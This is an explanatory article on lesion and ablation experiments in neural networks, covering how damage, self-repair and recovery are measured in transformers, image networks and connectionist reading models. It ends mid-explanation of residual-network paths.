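# Lesion and Ablation Tests on Neural Networks: What Recovery After Damage Shows

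## What a lesion test is and where the method comes from

In a lesion test, researchers deliberately damage part of a trained neural network and measure what the network can no longer do. Many tests also measure how much of the lost performance comes back, and under what conditions. The method comes from physiology, where researchers removed pieces of animal brains to find out what those pieces did. People who build, shrink and interpret language models now use it too.

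In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested VGG-19, an image-recognition network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They switched off a quarter of the filters (small pattern detectors) in one of the two layers where damage reduced accuracy most. They then retrained the network on the original pictures, keeping the layers before the damage fixed. After one pass through the training set, accuracy was within one percentage point of its original level. After further rounds of damage and retraining, about 80 percent of the layer's filters were gone, and accuracy was still within four points of the original.

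The recovery came from the training procedure, which compared the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusted the weights until the errors shrank. This could have happened without the network detecting that any filters were missing. Recovery after damage can have several different causes, and the main difficulty in interpreting a lesion test is finding out which one produced the recovery, and in particular whether the network monitors or models itself at all.

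### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and each layer takes the output of earlier ones as its input. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is called the unit's activation. Meyes and colleagues lesioned a very small network of this kind, with 20 units in its first hidden layer, which recognised handwritten digits with about 95 percent accuracy. Removing one of the 20 units lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4.

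Language models are mostly transformers, and their layout makes lesions unusually easy. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, also called blocks, each with two parts. The attention part contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position by itself. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, writes one block as

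$$x'_\ell = x_\ell + \mathrm{MHA}_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell)$$

where $x_\ell$ is the vector that enters block $\ell$ and MHA stands for all the attention heads together. The plus signs are the important part. No block replaces the vector; each one adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, describes every layer as reading from the stream and writing its result back by addition. Take one term out of a sum and the sum still exists, which is why a transformer with a missing layer at least produces an output. VGG-19 has no such bypass: with a whole layer silenced, nothing gets through.

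After the last block, the model converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Garcia's equations leave out normalisation, a step that rescales the vector to a standard size before a component uses it. If a lesion disables a head that used to add a large vector, the rescaling changes how strongly everything else in the stream counts, so local damage has effects throughout the model. The step is not always essential, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

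The models needed further training along the way, after which their loss (the error in predicting the next token) was only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model's on one filtered test set. Because their weights had time to adjust, this result doesn't show that normalisation can be switched off in a model without further training.

### From animal brains to language models

Pierre Flourens, a French physiologist of the early nineteenth century, cut out parts of animals' nervous systems and observed what the animals could still do. *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* credits him with the first experimental proof that different parts have different functions. He assigned movement to the cerebellum, the vital functions to the medulla, and perception, memory and will to the hemispheres. He saw no such division within the hemispheres, and in 1824 he proposed that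 their parts are equipotential, meaning that one part can perform the functions of another.

A century later, the American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to find where a rat's brain stores what it has learned. He made lesions of different sizes in different regions of the cortex and tested the rats in mazes of varying difficulty. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, his 1929 monograph reported that the location of a lesion hardly mattered, while its size mattered a great deal, especially in the harder mazes. Lashley called the effect of size mass action, and he drew on Flourens's idea to explain why location hardly mattered. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes his definition of equipotentiality as "the apparent capacity of any intact part" to carry out functions lost elsewhere. His conclusion that memories are distributed within areas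 of the cortex became well established in psychology, though *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) disputes it.

Researchers extended lesion studies from brain tissue to artificial neural networks in the 1980s, with the rise of connectionism, which models the mind using networks of simple units. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers train a network on a mental task, damage it, compare its errors with those of neurological patients, and draw conclusions about how healthy people do the task. One of the earliest examples was Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice's reading network, whose errors after damage resembled those of people with acquired dyslexia.

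Engineers arrived at the same operation with a different aim. Pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster, and the engineer hopes that nothing happens. An early method, Optimal Brain Damage (1990), estimates the cost of removing a weight $w_i$ before anyone removes it. In a fully trained network the loss sits near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero and the curvature decides:

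$$\Delta L_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} w_i^2$$

Here $H_{ii}$ measures how sharply the loss curves along that weight. Removing a large weight may raise the loss less than removing a small one if the loss curves less sharply along the large weight. The formula leaves out interactions between weights, which becomes a problem when parts depend on one another. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same expansion of the loss to choose whole blocks of layers to remove.

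Ablation studies of language models combine both aims. A typical recent example, *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026), reports ablating each of the 30 layers in SmolLM2-135M, a small model. Ablating layer 11 raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by more than 63,000 percent, while ablating the first layer left it unchanged. The increase for layer 11 shows that the other layers, with their current weights, cannot work without what it supplies. It doesn't justify the paper's name for the layer, the "model brain", because a layer that merely kept the residual stream in a usable format could cause an equally large increase.

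### Ways to lesion a network

Researchers use the words "ablate" and "remove" for operations that do different things to a network.

| Lesion | What it destroys | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: set a component's output to zero | Information about the input, and the component's usual average output | All other components, with their weights |
| Mean ablation: substitute the average output over many inputs | Whatever varied from input to input | The constant part, on which later layers may rely |
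| Resample ablation: substitute the output from another input | Information about the present input | Realistic values, but with information about the wrong input |
| Cutting connections: set chosen weights to zero | Particular routes between units | The units and their other routes |
| Weight noise: add random numbers to the weights | Precision | A blurred version of what the part had learned |
| Re-initialisation: put fresh starting values in place of the weights | Everything the part had learned | Its place, size and wiring |
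| Deleting a layer | Everything the layer would have added | The residual stream and all other layers |

Deleting a layer from a transformer is equivalent to zero ablation, which sets everything the layer writes to the residual stream to zero. Later layers then lose both the layer's computation and its average contribution. Su and colleagues found that removing two nearby layers usually does more damage than the two separate removals added together. To check whether the missing averages explained the extra damage, they repeated the test with each layer replaced by its mean update. The extra damage remained, so they attribute it to the lost computation.

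Attention heads allow a more selective lesion. A head normally divides its attention over earlier tokens according to their content. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) forces the chosen heads to spread attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, so they still pass information forward but no longer weight tokens by content. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) uses resample ablation, which aims to remove a head's information about the present text without feeding later layers values that never occur in normal use.

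Something similar to re-initialisation can happen in practice when a large model trains across many machines and the failure of one erases a whole group of layers. *All is Not Lost* (2025) compares replacing the lost group with random values, a copy of the preceding group, or an average of the neighbouring groups before training resumes. Copying or averaging is a milder lesion than using random values, because the replacement weights come from layers that have already been trained.

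The choice of lesion can change the conclusion, though early connectionists mostly thought it did not. Guest and colleagues tested this by damaging two well-known models in several ways. In a model of routine action sequences, every form of damage except scaling down all the weights had equivalent effects. In a model of word meaning, the result depended on the training items. With one set, cutting connections impaired naming across categories, while weight noise impaired the naming of animals more than artefacts. With an older set, cutting connections made artefacts harder to name than animals. A pattern of deficits therefore depends on the damaged component, the kind of damage and the statistics of the training data, and a single lesion cannot separate their contributions.

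Garcia found that the choice of method also affects which layers of a language model appear interchangeable. Copying one layer's weights over another's tests whether the first layer can replace the second, while swapping the two layers tests only whether their order matters. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by the swap test did several times less harm than deleting layers chosen by the copy test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests did equally well.

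### Copies and substitutes

Two parts can cover for each other if they are copies, which biologists call redundancy, or if they are different parts that can do the same job, which they call degeneracy. The term does not imply decay here. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* gives a boat's twin engines as an example of redundancy and its sails and oars as an example of degeneracy. Edelman and Gally (2001) argue in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations.

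Lesions tested on a single task cannot distinguish copies of the same part from different parts that do the same job. In the digit network of Meyes and colleagues, removing certain pairs of units reduced performance more than the two single removals combined, and they infer that each unit had been covering for the other. The units could be copies, or they could be different detectors that happen to suffice for the same digits. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) note in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* that structurally different parts may give different outputs in other contexts. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the lesions on other tasks and see whether the two parts still substitute for each other.

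### Four things called recovery

Sometimes a network loses little performance when damaged, which is strictly speaking robustness rather than recovery. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) reports a borderline case in a small language model that could lose one layer but not two. The allowed drop in BLEU, a score for how closely output matches a reference text, was 0.01. Removing the layer that affected BLEU least kept the drop just within this limit on one computer but exceeded it by 0.0005 on another. Removing any two layers lowered BLEU by 0.08 to 0.15 on one type of problem. Whether a network counts as robust can therefore depend on the limit the experimenter chooses.

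In self-repair, later components change their output after a part is removed, with all weights fixed, so the total loss is smaller than the removed part's own contribution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, which must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In the intact model, one attention head adds only 0.07 to the correct name's logit advantage. After the heads that normally do this work are removed, it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen comparison head stays near zero. Compensation between whole layers is called the Hydra effect.

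VGG-19 relearned through further training, which changed its weights. The error signal came from outside the network and identified wrong answers but not which part had failed. Experimenters can also do the repair themselves. Su and colleagues removed 12 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which raised perplexity from 13.7 to 84.2. They then brought it down to 44.1 by fitting linear maps to activations recorded from the intact model, a repair that the damaged network played no part in finding.

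The remaining possibility is repair guided by self-monitoring, which requires evidence of three things. First, some activity in the network must carry a signal about the fault that distinguishes a failed component from an unusual input. Second, the repair must use that signal, so that adding it to an undamaged network triggers the same compensation. Third, the repair must fail when the experimenter removes the signal but leaves the compensating parts able to work. Without the third condition, an experimenter could destroy the backup and mistake the failed repair for evidence of monitoring.

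The evidence above does not show that the backup head in GPT-2 meets this standard. Removing earlier heads changes the stream that later heads take as input, so a later head's output can change even though its weights are fixed. The backup head could therefore contribute more after damage because it responds to the text in the stream, without carrying any information about the state of the model.

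In *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) simulated a person hearing a word and repeating it, using either a preferred system or a less practised alternative. A higher level of the model infers which system is in use and adjusts how heavily the lower level weights its evidence. When the researchers disconnected the preferred system completely, the alternative took over. When they partly damaged both systems, the higher level had trouble identifying the better one, and long-run performance suffered far more than after the complete disconnection.

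This system has a signal about its own state that steers what happens next, but the evidence that repair depends on the signal is incomplete. All four simulated lesions damaged the two word systems or their capacity to learn, and none removed only the higher level's inference. Partial damage to both word systems makes the signal less clear and also weakens the parts that would have to take over, so either effect could explain the poor recovery. The authors also built the selecting level by hand, so the study does not show whether ordinary training would produce one.

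## How damage and recovery are measured

A damaged network's final score depends on both how much function the lesion removed and how much came back. A network that loses little can end at the same accuracy as one that loses a great deal and regains most of it. To separate damage from recovery, researchers need a measure of damage that excludes recovery.

The amount by which the weights change is a poor measure of damage. Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, instead compare a network's outputs on the same input before and after. For a small change $\mathrm{d}w$ to the weights $w$, the squared distance between the outputs is approximately

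$$|f(x, w+\mathrm{d}w) - f(x, w)|^2 \approx \mathrm{d}w^{T} J^{T} J \, \mathrm{d}w$$

where $J$ lists how fast each output changes with each weight. The outputs barely move along most directions in weight space and move sharply along a few. An image-recognition network, VGG-11, started at 91 percent accuracy. Random weight changes of a fixed total size left it between 88 and 91 percent, while a change of the same order along the sensitive directions cut it to 13 percent.

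Accuracy is also a coarse measure. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a compressed language model can keep similar accuracy while some answers switch from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Studies of self-repair therefore mostly measure logits, which fall before any answer changes.

### Total and direct effects

Two measures from causal inference, the total effect and the direct effect, apply when the weights are fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes the total effect as what an ordinary controlled experiment measures, where the experimenter changes one variable, lets everything else respond, and records the outcome. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the variable while holding everything else constant.

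McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, apply both to neural networks. Let $Z$ be a component's output, and let $z'$ be the value that an ablation puts in its place. $Y(u)$ is the score on input $u$, usually a logit. $M$ stands for all the other components, and $m(u)$ for their outputs in the intact network. Then

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y(u)$$

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z',\, M=m(u))) - Y(u)$$

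where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. Both effects are negative when the ablation lowers the score.

Measuring this direct effect in people would require testing the same person both with and without the treatment, which Pearl notes is rarely feasible. An experimenter can run the same network under both conditions. The effect is even easier to measure in a transformer because, once the scale of the final normalisation is fixed, the logits are a sum of what the components wrote to the residual stream. A component's direct effect is the change in its own term of that sum.

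A component can affect a prediction directly only through what it writes at the position where the prediction is made. What it writes at earlier positions reaches the prediction through later attention heads, so it has no direct effect, even if the model depends on it. Measures of repair based on direct effects can therefore miss part of what happens after a lesion. McGrath and colleagues note that a compensating layer might also replace information that other layers use, and that their measurements don't determine whether this happens.

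The measured effect also depends on the values at which the experimenter holds the other variables. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. If the experimenter holds aspirin at zero, its level without the drug, the drug has no direct effect, but at a higher level of aspirin it does. Backup components pose a similar problem, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* scores candidate backups only after removing the components they might replace.

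### Self-repair as a difference

If nothing downstream responded to an ablation, the total effect would equal the direct effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the gap between them as their measure:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the ablated head's own contribution to it. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is

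$$-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

The example assumes that the ablated head contributes nothing. Resample ablation usually comes close to this, because a head's output on an unrelated text rarely supports the correct token. If the replacement output still contributed 0.1, the head's contribution would have fallen by 0.4, and self-repair would be 0.2.

The measure can also be negative. If the logit in this example fell by 0.8, self-repair would be −0.3, meaning that later components had made the drop larger, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. However, the meaning of a negative value depends on the head's original contribution. A head that normally lowers the correct logit has a negative direct effect, so any response that makes up for its absence also gives a negative number.

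A positive value doesn't show that any later component responded. An ablation that shrinks the residual stream also lowers the final normalisation's divisor, from $S$ to $S'$. If every later head and MLP stays exactly as it was, the logit still changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

In an invented case, the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the stream shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 to the original logit and increases the head's loss to 0.51, for a net change of −0.21. Self-repair is then 0.29, almost the same as in the first example, though no component compensated for the head.

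A percentage of the direct effect is a useless measure of self-repair when the direct effect is small. Suppose one prompt has a direct effect of 1.0 with 0.3 repaired, and another has a direct effect of 0.02 with 0.1 repaired. The percentages are 30 and 500, which average 265 percent. Gupta and colleagues instead divide the average repair by the average direct effect, which gives about 39 percent here. McGrath and colleagues fit a line through the results from many prompts. A slope below one means incomplete compensation, which they found in all but the earlier layers.

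### Dividing the repair among components

To find out where compensation comes from, McGrath and colleagues add up the changes in direct effect after the damaged layer. If the experimenter ablates the attention part of layer $k$ in a model with $L$ layers, the compensatory effect is

$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(\mathrm{attention}_l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(\mathrm{MLP}_l)$$

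The MLP sum starts at layer $k$ because that layer's MLP runs after its attention heads. Each $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is a part's direct effect in the damaged network minus its direct effect in the intact one. Rushing and Nanda use a similar sum and add a separate term for the final normalisation.

A compensatory effect can arise in two quite different ways, as a toy model in *The Hydra Effect* shows. An output $y$ is the sum of a component $x$, which copies the input $u$, and a later component $f$. If $f$ is a counterweight, it always subtracts what $x$ adds, so $f=-x$. If $f$ is a backup, it gives zero while $x$ equals $u$, and otherwise gives $u$. With an invented input of 2, setting $x$ to zero produces these values:

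| | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of $f$ before ablation | −2 | 0 |
| Contribution of $f$ after ablation | 0 | 2 |
| Direct effect of ablating $x$ | −2 | −2 |
| Compensatory effect | +2 | +2 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 |

All three effects agree, so an experimenter has to look at what $f$ contributed before the ablation.

The backup rule checks whether $x$ equals $u$, which resembles fault detection, but the subtraction $f=u-x$ gives the same backup values in the table without any check. Only a partial lesion separates the two rules. When $x$ is reduced from 2 to 1, the checking rule gives 2 and the subtraction gives 1. A complete ablation is therefore a poor way to look for a switch that responds to faults. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the same point about real models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They add that zero, mean and resample ablation remove different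 amounts of signal, so their results are hard to compare without calibration.

Gupta and colleagues separate the two kinds of compensation in their accounts. They use the same two-name task as *Conditional Co-Ablation* and score the right name's logit minus the wrong one's. Retrieval heads find the right name in the text and raise its logit, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the name that the model is about to choose. After damage to the retrieval heads,

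$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution that those heads lost and $H$ is the fall in the final score. $R$ is the amount by which suppression weakened, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. A third of the repair in this case was therefore existing opposition letting up.

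The same calculation works for damage that leaves the heads running. In Pythia-410M, a smaller model, the researchers rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads to 4-bit numbers, using a deliberately poor method. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the score fell by only 0.54, so 68 percent of the loss did not reach the output.

Comparing models requires damaging them equally. The ten strongest heads contribute different amounts in different models, so Gupta and colleagues compare models at the same $D$ rather than the same number of ablated heads. When ablating whole heads doesn't produce the required loss, they weaken the last head only partly.

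Adding up changes can still mislead, because increases and decreases cancel. In Pythia-12B, the largest model tested, the surviving attention heads compensated for only 0.07 logits in total. The researchers then repeated the ablation while holding the heads that had responded most helpfully at their original outputs. Harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, an increase about four times the 0.07 total. This procedure gives better evidence of whether a response matters because it measures what the response achieves, including its influence on later components.

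### Recovery through retraining

Once the weights change, the parts of the damaged network no longer do what they did before, and a comparison of direct effects loses much of its meaning. Performance $P$ gives a simpler measure. The recovered fraction is

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{lesioned}}}{P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{lesioned}}}$$

Suppose a network scores 90 percent before a lesion, 40 percent after it, and 85 percent after retraining. It has regained 45 of the 50 points it lost, so its recovered fraction is 0.9.

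The recovery to 85 percent may only mean that the task is easy to learn, not that most of the network's knowledge survived the lesion. To check, the experimenter takes an untrained network with random weights, removes the same parts, and trains it on the same data for the same number of steps. If this network reaches 80 percent, only 5 of the 85 points come from earlier learning, because the retraining alone can account for the other 80.

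The 5-point gap holds only for that amount of training. After a few steps, the lesioned network might score 70 percent and the untrained one 30. A large early gap shows that the old weights speed up relearning, even if they add little to the final score. Detecting this speedup requires measuring both networks during training, not just at the end.

The reference score in the denominator also needs a control, because retraining might have improved the intact network too. If the same extra training raised an intact copy from 90 to 95 percent, the recovered fraction would fall from 0.9 to 0.82. When a lesion lowers the score by only half a point, the denominator is so small that ordinary variation between training runs can make no recovery look like full recovery.

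Some repair procedures never produce a score for the lesioned network before repair. Raghavan and colleagues adjust the undamaged weights while the damage is still spreading, along a path chosen to keep the outputs as steady as possible. They compare the result with the same damage and no adjustment to find how much the damage alone would have lowered performance.

### Settling into a new equilibrium

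In a recurrent network, activity feeds back into the same units, so it can keep changing after a lesion even if the weights are fixed. The network may settle without returning to its old state. Soil scientists face the same problem, because the microbes in a disturbed soil rarely return to their previous level of activity. In *Defining and quantifying the resilience of responses to disturbance*, Todman, Fraser and colleagues (2016) therefore measure how long a soil takes to settle separately from how close it comes to its original level. A soil that settles quickly can end further from that level than one that settles slowly.

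For a neural network, four quantities describe recovery to a new equilibrium:

- **Return time:** how long the network takes to settle. Todman and colleagues count a return as complete at about 95 percent of the way to the new level.
- **Remaining loss:** performance before damage minus performance at the new equilibrium.
- **Internal distance:** how far the new pattern of activity lies from the old one.
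- **Stability:** whether the network returns to the new equilibrium after a second disturbance.

One invented unit is enough to show all four. At each step it multiplies its value by a weight $a$ and adds a constant input of 1:

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + 1$$

The value stops changing when $x = 1/(1-a)$. With $a=0.8$, the unit rests at 5. A lesion that cuts $a$ to 0.5 moves the resting value to 2. The unit then passes through 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375. After five steps it has covered more than 95 percent of the distance to 2, so its return time is 5 and its internal distance is 3.

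The remaining loss depends on what the damaged unit's value is used for. The value settles at 2, so no function is lost if a later unit only requires a value above 1.5, but most of it is lost if that unit requires a value near 5. The damaged unit is also stable, because when its value is pushed up to 6, it falls to 4, 3 and then 2.5 as it returns towards 2.

Nothing in the unit represents the damage, the old weight or the value 5. A new unit built with $a=0.5$ and started at 5 would follow exactly the same path, so settling after a lesion is not evidence of self-monitoring. A short return time also doesn't mean that a network is in good condition. Before the lesion, the unit would have recovered more slowly, taking 14 steps to make up 95 percent of any disturbance.

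Disturbing a network's activity is different from damaging its weights. If $a$ stays at 0.8 and the experimenter pushes the unit's value from 5 to 3, the value climbs back to 5 because the old equilibrium still exists. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) tested this kind of disturbance on a grid of cells that together draw a lizard. Each cell has 16 numbers, four for colour and opacity and twelve hidden, and all the cells use the same small network to update them. The researchers set every number in a circular patch to zero and left the network's weights unchanged.

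They then tracked two measures, the colour error inside the patch and the distance between the cells' internal state and its value before the damage. Both are necessary because the picture can look right while the internal state is different. Parts of the internal state also keep fluctuating when the picture is stable, so the distance means little unless it exceeds this normal variation.

Simulations of brain tissue raise the same question about internal activity and performance. *Firing rate homeostasis counteracts changes in stability of recurrent neural networks* (2019) models the loss of synapses in Alzheimer's disease and notes that restoring neurons' firing rates may not preserve cognitive performance. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) notes that even a complete return to the old firing rate doesn't establish that this rate is the target that governs how neurons rewire.

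A second disturbance helps characterise the new state. Ecologists strengthen the disturbance until the system no longer returns, and *Quantifying the impact of ecological memory on the dynamics of interacting communities* measures resistance as the strongest disturbance from which the system still returns. The one-unit example would return from a push of any size because it has only one resting value, but a network with several resting values might settle at a different one. The experimenter can also make a second lesion instead of a push to test whether the network has any reserve left.

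### Three time scales

Which measures apply depends on the time scale of the change. During one forward pass, later components respond to the outputs of earlier ones, and the total, direct and compensatory effects describe the result. During recurrent settling, activity changes from step to step while the weights stay fixed, and the four equilibrium quantities apply. Retraining changes the weights over many examples, so measuring recovery requires the recovered fraction and an untrained baseline.

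Return time has no meaning for a purely feedforward pass, because each layer computes only once and there is no equilibrium over time to return to. When layer 20 makes up for damage to layer 18, it does so later in the order of computation. But generating text creates a loop, because each token the model produces becomes part of its input, and a lesioned model might recover over several tokens without retraining.

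Looped language models are an exception within the computation of a single token, because they apply the same group of layers in repeated rounds. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) studies one called Huginn, whose internal state tends towards a fixed point, a state that another round would leave unchanged. The paper counts a token as converged from the first round after which its state always changes by less than 2 percent per round. This is effectively a return time, but a slow system can meet the criterion before it is close to its fixed point. For example, the invented unit above would settle at 100 if its weight were 0.99. If it started at 50, it would change by only 1 percent in the next step, so it would count as converged at half its final value.

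Convergence alone doesn't guarantee stability. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) calls a looped model locally attractive if repeated rounds starting near a fixed point lead back to it. An experimenter can test this by slightly changing the model's state. The internal distance should be measured at the same layer before and after a lesion, because the layers inside a loop can each settle on a different state. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that this happens often, with the model cycling through the same series of states in every round. Comparing two different layers would therefore show a large distance even if the lesion had changed nothing.

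## What large lesions show about how a network is organised

Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice's 1991 reading network was recurrent, so its activity settled over several steps. They damaged it without changing the surviving weights, then compared its mistakes with those of people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Someone with deep dyslexia may read RIVER as "ocean", a semantic error, and SCANDAL as "sandals", a visual error. Semantic errors suggest trouble with meaning and visual errors suggest trouble with spelling, yet nearly every patient who makes semantic errors also makes visual ones. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the original experiment and tests how far its results generalise.

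### Damage to a reading network

The network learned to turn the spellings of 40 short words into their meanings. It had 28 input units, each for one letter in one position, and 68 output units for features of meaning such as "has legs" or "found on farms". A direct pathway ran from the input units through 40 intermediate units to the meaning units. Another 60 "clean-up" units received input from the meaning units and sent output back to them. This loop gradually turned a rough first pattern into an exact meaning.

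After training, each word's meaning was an attractor, a pattern that activity settles into from any starting pattern that is similar enough. The starting patterns that lead to an attractor form its basin. Attractors help the network distinguish words like CAT and COT, which look alike but mean different things. The direct pathway can give the two words similar starting patterns, as long as each one falls in the right basin, because activity then settles into the correct meaning for each word.

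A single lesion can make the network confuse a word with one that is similar in spelling or with one that is similar in meaning. The lesion can shift a word's starting pattern or distort the basins, and either change may send CAT into a neighbouring basin. That basin may belong to COT, because similar spellings give similar starting patterns, or to DOG, because similar meanings lie close together.

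Hinton and Shallice removed units, cut connections or added noise to the weights at different sites. They counted an output as an answer only if it was close to one word's meaning and clearly further from every other word's. Lesions at every site but one produced visual errors, semantic errors and errors that were both (CAT read as "rat") more often than random guessing would. Damage near the letter units gave relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meaning units gave more semantic ones. A patient who makes both kinds of error may therefore have damage in only one place.

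Plaut and Shallice then built five networks with different numbers of units, densities of connections and positions for the clean-up loop. All five produced the same combination of errors, except at a few sites where errors were very rare. The original network made more mixed errors than two independent causes would produce, but two of the five new networks did not. The more vulnerable half of the direct pathway also differed between networks.

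A damaged network sometimes kept information about a word even when it gave no answer. When Hinton and Shallice cut every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network named only 40 percent of the words. In 92 percent of the trials with no answer, the output was still closer to the correct category than to any of the other four.

Attractors also explain some of the network's resistance to damage. In the new network most like the original, cutting 30 percent of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units left 22 percent of words correct, while cutting 30 percent of those from the meaning units to the clean-up units left 85 percent correct. Strong attractors after the site of a lesion increase the number of correct answers, because settling can undo a distortion. They also increase the number of wrong words, because the network settles into the meaning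 nearest the distorted pattern, which may be the wrong one.

*Attractor dynamics in word recognition* (2000) reports that an intact recurrent network given degraded input makes the same combination of semantic and visual errors as a damaged one. People without dyslexia also make both kinds of error when recognising degraded words. The errors alone therefore cannot show whether the network is damaged or its input is degraded.

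Plaut and Shallice found a signal that could, in principle, be used for monitoring. Some patients are more confident in their visual errors than in their semantic ones. The researchers estimated confidence in another type of recurrent network by measuring how fast its activity settled and how good the resulting pattern was. Both measures pointed to the same difference as in the patients. But the researchers took these measurements from outside, and the network did not use them to change its answer, so they are not evidence of self-monitoring.

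### Why damage to both halves is worse

Damage to one side of the brain often does little harm, while damage to both sides can be severe. The patient HM suffered profound memory loss after a surgeon removed the hippocampus on both sides, whereas removal on one side usually has a mild effect. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013) used artificial networks to find an explanation other than the obvious one, that both sides store the same information.

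Their main network linked the names, descriptions and appearance of 48 objects through two pools of hidden units, one for each side of the brain. Connections were dense within each pool and sparse between them. They either cut connections in one pool or spread the same total damage over both. Even destroying one pool completely had a relatively small effect on naming pictures and matching words to them, while cutting half the connections in each pool did far more harm.

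A simpler feedforward version shows why. The researchers compared the pattern that an object's name produces in the hidden units with the pattern that its picture produces. They measured the match with the cosine, which is 1 when two patterns differ only in strength. Let $R_l$ and $R_r$ be the fractions of connections that survive on the left and right. Damage multiplies the cosine on each side by the surviving fraction. It also weakens that side's signal, so the left side's share of the overall cosine becomes $R_l/(R_l+R_r)$, and likewise for the right. If both sides start with a cosine of 1, the overall match is

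$$\cos = \frac{R_l^2 + R_r^2}{R_l + R_r}$$

Cutting half of the connections on both sides gives a match of 0.5, cutting half on just one side gives 0.83, and cutting all of them on one side gives 1. So when only one side is half cut, destroying the rest of it would improve the match, because a partly damaged pool still adds a distorted signal, while a destroyed pool adds nothing that differs between objects. The simulations followed the same U-shaped curve.

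Spare copies do not explain this result. In the feedforward version, the two pools have identical connections to the input and output, so training could not favour placing copies on opposite sides. When the researchers removed whole units from that network's hidden patterns, taking them from one side or from both made no reliable difference. Schapiro and colleagues do not rule out copies in real brains, but their networks show that a system can survive losing half of itself without such copies.

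The speech model of Sajid and colleagues also coped better with one destroyed system than with two partly damaged ones, but it had a higher level that inferred which system was in use. The network with two pools has no such level, and its damaged pool loses influence only because its signal is weaker. A shift towards the healthy part is therefore not evidence that a network has identified the damaged one.

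### Deleting and swapping layers

Lesions in deep networks can remove whole layers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted individual blocks from an image-recognition network of 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks. Each block added its output to its input, as transformer blocks do, so its input could also bypass it. Deleting one block made no noticeable difference to performance, except for the few blocks that reduced the size of the image, whose deletion did modest harm. In a 15-layer VGG network without these bypasses, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance.

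To explain the difference, the researchers wrote the network out as a set of paths. With two blocks, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an input $y_0$, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

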